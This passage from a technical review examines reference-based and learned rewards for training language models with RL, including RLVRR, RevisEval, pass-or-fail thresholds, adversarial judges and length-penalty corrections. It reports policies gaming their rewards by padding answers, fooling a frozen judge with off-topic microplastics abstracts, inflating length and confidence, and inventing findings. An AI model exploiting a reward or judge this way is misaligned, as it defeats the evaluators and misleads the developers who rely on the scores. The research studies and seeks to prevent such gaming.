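| Study | Comparison in the judge's prompt | Features of answers tracked | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Reference answer | None reported | Two benchmarks with GPT-4 judges |
| Gunjal and colleagues, reference ratings | Reference answer | None in the main results | HealthBench with the training judge; multiple-choice questions |
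| Chen and colleagues | Starting model's answer | Length; supported and unsupported claims | Original VeriScore; GPT-4o |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Criteria from references | Length; number of claims; incorrect claims | Three-model panel, with and without criteria |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Deceptive patterns, by reading outputs | gpt-oss-120b; Arena-Hard |
| Wang and colleagues | Criteria | The planted feature | Score without the bonus; three benchmarks |

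Part of the pattern seen with ROUGE has recurred with grading judges. In three of these studies, the training score rose while a separate judge's quality ratings stalled or fell, as human ratings did in the early summarization experiments. But those judges had no reference answer in their prompts, and the outputs, where known, became padded, boastful or evasive. This resembles overlap gaming more than reference mimicry.

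Neither experiment observed a loss of quality when the judge did see a reference answer. This is weak evidence of safety, because one experiment used a single round of DPO in which even ROUGE did no harm, and the other relied heavily on its training judge for grading. Neither group reported measuring whether the policies moved towards their references in style.

This measurement would take few resources. At each saved checkpoint, researchers could give the policy new prompts and compare its answers with reference answers on length, formatting and shared phrases. They could do the same for a policy trained with the same judge but no reference. If only the policy trained with references moved towards them, people could rate both policies' answers without seeing the references to show whether the answers had also improved.

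## Reducing the reward for resemblance

Developers can reduce the reward for resemblance by changing what they take from a reference, which references they use, how finely they grade responses, or how they train the judge. Researchers designed most of these methods to make rewards more accurate, so few of their experiments measured mimicry directly.

### Scoring selected content

Overlap metrics give credit for every shared word, including "the" and "in". Jiang and colleagues proposed RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), which scores only keywords from the reference and averages the result with a style score. GPT-4o-mini prepares both parts before training. It lists key points using only the question, picks one- or two-word keywords from the reference for each point, and writes three to six weighted checks of length and formatting.

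During training, a program finds the keywords in each rollout and lists them in the order in which they occur. If K_z is this list for the reference, K_y is the list for the rollout, and there are M key points, the content score is

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|, |K_y^m|)}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. The style score adds up the weights of the checks that the rollout passes.

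The content score depends heavily on which words are chosen as keywords. If "1937" is the only keyword in "The bridge opened to traffic in 1937", both correct answers from the earlier example score 1 for content and the answer with 1936 scores 0. If "opened" is also a keyword, the correct answer "Cars first crossed it in 1937" scores 0.5, the same as the wrong answer with 1936.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

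| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| SFT on the same prompts | 26.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 |
| GRPO, reward model without references | 28.8 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 |
| RLVRR without the style score | 28.3 |
| RLVRR with randomly chosen keywords | 27.0 |
| RLVRR without the content score | 18.1 |
| RLVRR with keywords in any order | 17.8 |

An LLM judge produced most of these scores, but the main methods ranked the same on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether an answer follows instructions. RLVRR scored 37.7%, SFT 31.8% and BLEU 29.2%. BLEU also did worse when training started from an assistant model, lowering the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 40.9 to 39.4, while RLVRR raised it to 46.3. This supports the idea that BLEU's earlier success depended partly on starting from base models.

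The version that ignored order scored an answer by the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in it. Extra text can never lower that score, and the policy padded its answers to collect more keywords. The full formula discourages this because repeated keywords make K_y longer. An answer that mentions both "opened" and "1937" twice scores 2/4 instead of 2/2.

RLVRR still beats BLEU by 3.2 points when its keywords are chosen at random, so much of its advantage seems to come from its scoring formula and style checks, and less from identifying the important words.

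Removing the style checks, which deliberately reward resemblance to the references, reduced performance by 2.8 points. Scores fell by 6.8 points on Arena-Hard and 4.1 on AlpacaEval, which both use an LLM judge to compare answers, but by only 1.1 on IFEval. This pattern would arise if copying the references' presentation mainly made answers more appealing to the judge, though better organization can also help readers.

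Jiang and colleagues used the cosine similarity of embeddings to compare the trained policies' answers with the references on 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 unseen ones. RLVRR scored 0.84 on training prompts and 0.78 on unseen ones, and SFT scored 0.85 and 0.76. The RLVRR policy ended up about as close to the references as the SFT policy, which was trained to copy them. These scores do not separate content from style, and they do not show how far either policy moved because there is no score for the starting model.

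Preparation for RLVRR cost only $21.36 in API fees, and training steps took only 0.71% longer than with random rewards. Its main weakness is that matching keywords does not show that a sentence is true. For example, "The bridge had not opened by 1937" contains both keywords in the right order and would get full marks for content.

### Several references for each prompt

With more than one reference, an answer doesn't have to match one author's wording to score well. Suppose the bridge prompt has a second reference, "Cars first crossed the bridge in 1937", and each answer gets the higher of its two ROUGE-1 scores. The gap between the two correct answers shrinks from 0.53 to 0.06. But the wrong answer, with the year 1936, still scores highest, at 0.86, so the extra reference makes the metric less sensitive to wording without making it better at detecting errors. GRPO would also magnify the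 remaining 0.06 gap in a group where every answer is correct.

RLVRR uses three references in this way and keeps the best score for each key point. This raised the average only slightly, from 30.7 with one reference to 31.1 with three. GPT-4o-mini wrote all three references, so they were probably similar in many ways, and the extra references affected only the content score.

References from different models should have fewer habits in common. Shi and colleagues had 11 open models judge each pair of answers several times, each time with a reference from a different frontier model, and took a majority vote. Across four datasets, voting raised agreement with human annotators from 78.2% to 78.9% with the RefEval prompt and from 77.0% to 77.9% with RefMatch. Putting three references into one prompt led to lower agreement than using one, at 76.2% when the judge considered similarity to the whole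 set and 74.8% when it looked for the best match to any of them.

Voting with several references could cancel a preference for one author's style, but Shi and colleagues measured only agreement with people and did not train a policy on the votes. Voting with three references would also triple the number of comparisons, which was already 600,000 for 60,000 instructions in their DPO experiments.

### A reference made from the answer

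A fixed reference is least helpful when a good answer can take many forms. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore creates a new reference for each answer. A language model revises the answer to correct its faults, and the judge then scores the original using the revised version as the reference. For a pair of answers, the model revises one chosen at random, using the other as guidance.

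In one example, the user asked which word group "happy" and "joyful" belong to. One answer classified only "happy" as an emotion, and the other said "Emotions". The fixed reference, GPT-4's own answer, called the words synonyms. The judge criticized both answers for not mentioning synonyms and chose the incomplete one. With the revised reference, "Emotions", it chose the better answer.

The table gives GPT-4's agreement with human preferences, in percent.

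| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| Revised answer | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 | 78.1 |

Revision helped most on AlpacaFarm, where the fixed reference had made the judge worse. On LLMBar, where instructions tend to have one correct answer, the fixed reference did slightly better than the revised one. The contrast was clearest for story endings, where GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.24 without a reference, 0.18 with a human-written ending and 0.25 with a revised one. A policy trained with the human-written endings as references could get less reward for a good plot just because the reference had a different one.

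A revised reference keeps the answer's wording except where the reviser finds fault, so the policy has no stored style to imitate. When the method compares two answers, a judge that rewards resemblance to the reference would prefer the answer the reviser worked on. Because that answer is chosen at random, the preference would add noise to training but would not push the policy in a consistent direction.

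The policy could still learn the reviser's habits, because an answer written as the reviser would write it needs the fewest changes. The reviser must also find errors without a stored answer. If it has not learned when the bridge opened, the incorrect "1936" will stay in the new reference. A reviser could take the facts from a stored reference and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

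Their experiments covered only evaluation. In GRPO, a group of 16 rollouts would need 16 new references, whereas one stored reference serves the whole group. The extra computation alone does not explain the better judgements, since a vote over three judgements without a reference was less accurate on all three datasets.

### Pass or fail in place of fine grades

Applying a threshold to a judge's scores can give equally correct answers the same reward. The invented grading judge gives the three bridge answers scores of 0.995, 0.979 and 0.026. With a threshold of 0.5, their rewards become 1, 1 and 0, and a group with only correct answers produces no update.

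The quality of long answers varies more gradually, so some will fall close to any threshold. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and resemblance adds at most 0.03 to the score. Resemblance can then change the verdict only for answers whose quality is less than 0.03 below the threshold, or about 3% of the total, but it can raise their reward from zero to full.

The programs that check style in RLVRR apply thresholds to an answer's resemblance to the reference. GPT-4o-mini writes them to accept approximate matches, so an answer of roughly the right length gains nothing by matching the reference's length more exactly. The style score levelled off after about 60 steps while the content score continued to rise, as one would expect if the policy soon satisfied most of the style checks.

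Pass-or-fail scores waste many rollouts. If each rollout has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts in a group will fail, in which case the policy learns nothing from the group. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) proposes steering pass rates towards one half. The policy continues from the opening of an earlier rollout, using a successful one on hard prompts and a failed one on easy prompts. A controller adjusts how much of the earlier rollout to reuse. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, pass rates ended between 0.49 and 0.54, even for prompts on which only one in eight of the original rollouts had passed.

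A threshold also doesn't help if policies can fool the judge. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a policy to write abstracts of research papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each generated abstract beside a real one and had to pick the real one. The policy got a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract and 0 otherwise. All the real abstracts were medical or biomedical, as Haiku's prompt mentioned. The reward rose steadily, but at the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The policy had found a theme that fooled Haiku, and its abstracts did not match the references even in subject.

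### Retraining the judge during the run

Haiku did not change during that run, so a trick that worked kept working. Bou and colleagues' main method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains the judge alongside the policy. The judge receives a prompt and one answer, without a reference, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set rather than the policy. This probability is the policy's reward. The judge then learns from a new batch of references and rollouts.

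This looks like a reward for pure resemblance, since nobody tells the judge which answers are correct. But retraining changes which kinds of resemblance earn reward. If the judge sees equal numbers of references and rollouts, the best possible estimate for an answer y is

$$D(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + \pi(y)}$$

where p(y) is the answer's probability among the references and π(y) is its probability under the policy.

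Suppose 60% of the references have headings and 20% of the policy's answers do, and the two sets are otherwise alike. An answer with headings scores 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, and one without scores 0.33, so the policy starts to use more headings. Once 60% of its answers have them, both kinds score 0.5 and headings no longer affect the score. If the policy overshoots to 90%, an answer with headings scores 0.40 and one without scores 0.80. With a frozen judge, the scores would stay at 0.75 and 0.33, and the policy would learn to put headings in every answer.

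Retraining the judge removes the reward for a stylistic feature only once the policy uses it as often as the references do, so the policy still learns to mimic their style. The judge then has to rely on other differences, including errors, to tell the policy's outputs from the references.

Bou and colleagues tested whether this leads to correct answers on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression in code that reaches a target number (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. Programs can check the answers to all three, but RAL used these checks only for evaluation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

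| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Reward from a checking program | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

In column order, the smaller judges had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones had 4, 32 and 32 billion. With a large enough judge, RAL matched the checking program on the first two tasks, although it trained for longer. The larger judges' scores also tracked how far a wrong number was from the right one, so the policy received some guidance even when every rollout in a group was wrong. That may be why RAL beat the pass-or-fail program on molecular formulas, though SFT did better than either.

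Numbers and formulas leave little room for style, so these results are weak evidence about long answers. In another experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles alone. Biomedical scientists compared each generated abstract with a real one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, up from 44% before RAL training. They made the same mistake 21% to 37% of the time with abstracts from three frontier models.

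These percentages measure resemblance, meaning how well the abstracts pass for real ones. The trained policy's abstracts often cited preliminary findings, which the policy must have invented because it had seen only a title. Bou and colleagues thought the later abstracts were more coherently argued, but they did not separately measure scientific quality. The method rewards resemblance and moves the policy towards the references by design, so deciding whether this counts as mimicry would require that measurement.

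RAL also needs large judges and can be unstable. Bou and colleagues skipped updates when the judge became too accurate. In the grant experiment, they also mixed old rollouts into the judge's training data and smoothed changes in the reward, but the policy's success at fooling other judges still fluctuated.

### A learned reward with and without updates

A simpler version of the same idea allows a direct comparison of frozen and updated rewards. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The researchers fitted a small classifier to distinguish a policy's answers from 4,000 reference answers by GPT-5.1. The classifier used eight features of each answer: another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, length, and five measures of topic. The reward was the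 logarithm of the classifier's probability that the answer was a reference.

The starting model was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that had already gone through SFT on the references. With a frozen classifier, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the references averaged 532. The classifier had learned to associate greater length with the references, and nothing in its formula accounted for an answer becoming too long. By the end, it rated a random reference as more reference-like than a random answer from the policy only 7.6% of the time.

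When Wiliński and colleagues refitted the classifier during training, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the ranking figure near 54%, close to chance. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model to the original assistant model. SFT alone scored 79.0%.

| Classifier | With length as a feature | Without length |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 58.1 | 83.7 |
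| Refitted during training | 85.8 | 84.6 |

Removing length from the features worked almost as well as refitting. It worked better than refitting in runs that skipped SFT, where the refitted classifier scored 84.6 without length and 72.1 with it. A developer who knows which feature causes the problem may therefore be able to remove it instead of refitting.

The answers became nearly three times as long as the references, so their growth in length was not reference mimicry. But this experiment is one of the few in which researchers measured whether a policy moved towards its references. With refitting and no SFT, the distance between the features of the policy and the references fell by 69%. After SFT, the distance increased in the reported runs, but the best win rate also came from an SFT start, so getting closer to the references was separate from writing answers that a judge preferred.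 The features include ratings of quality as well as length and topic, so the distance does not measure style alone.

### Corrections that move the pressure elsewhere

Correcting a reward for one feature can make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward model that was given no reference answers and subtracting a penalty for each token. They did four runs at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

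As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes.

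Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressions of doubt make answers longer and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A length penalty further rewards leaving doubts out. This explains the rise in confidence, but the rise is small and seems unlikely to explain the whole loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may have harmed accuracy in other ways too.

They also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction has worked. Even with the same corrected reward and test answers, a correction that succeeds with one starting model can fail with another. The correction removes the correlation between reward and length in the test answers, but the trained policy writes different answers, in which length may be correlated with other features.

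Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five reward models, and the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original correlation with length. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would respond to this preference for shorter answers.

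A response can also resemble a reference in several related ways. If a developer removes the credit for matching length, a judge may still favour responses that copy the reference's headings, opening phrases or order of ideas. The RLVRR run that did not reward the reference's keyword order is a comparable case, because the policy padded its responses instead. No experiment has tested whether correcting one kind of mimicry increases another.

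Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction by optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward and measuring features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published studies of reward corrections they reviewed reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved to another feature.
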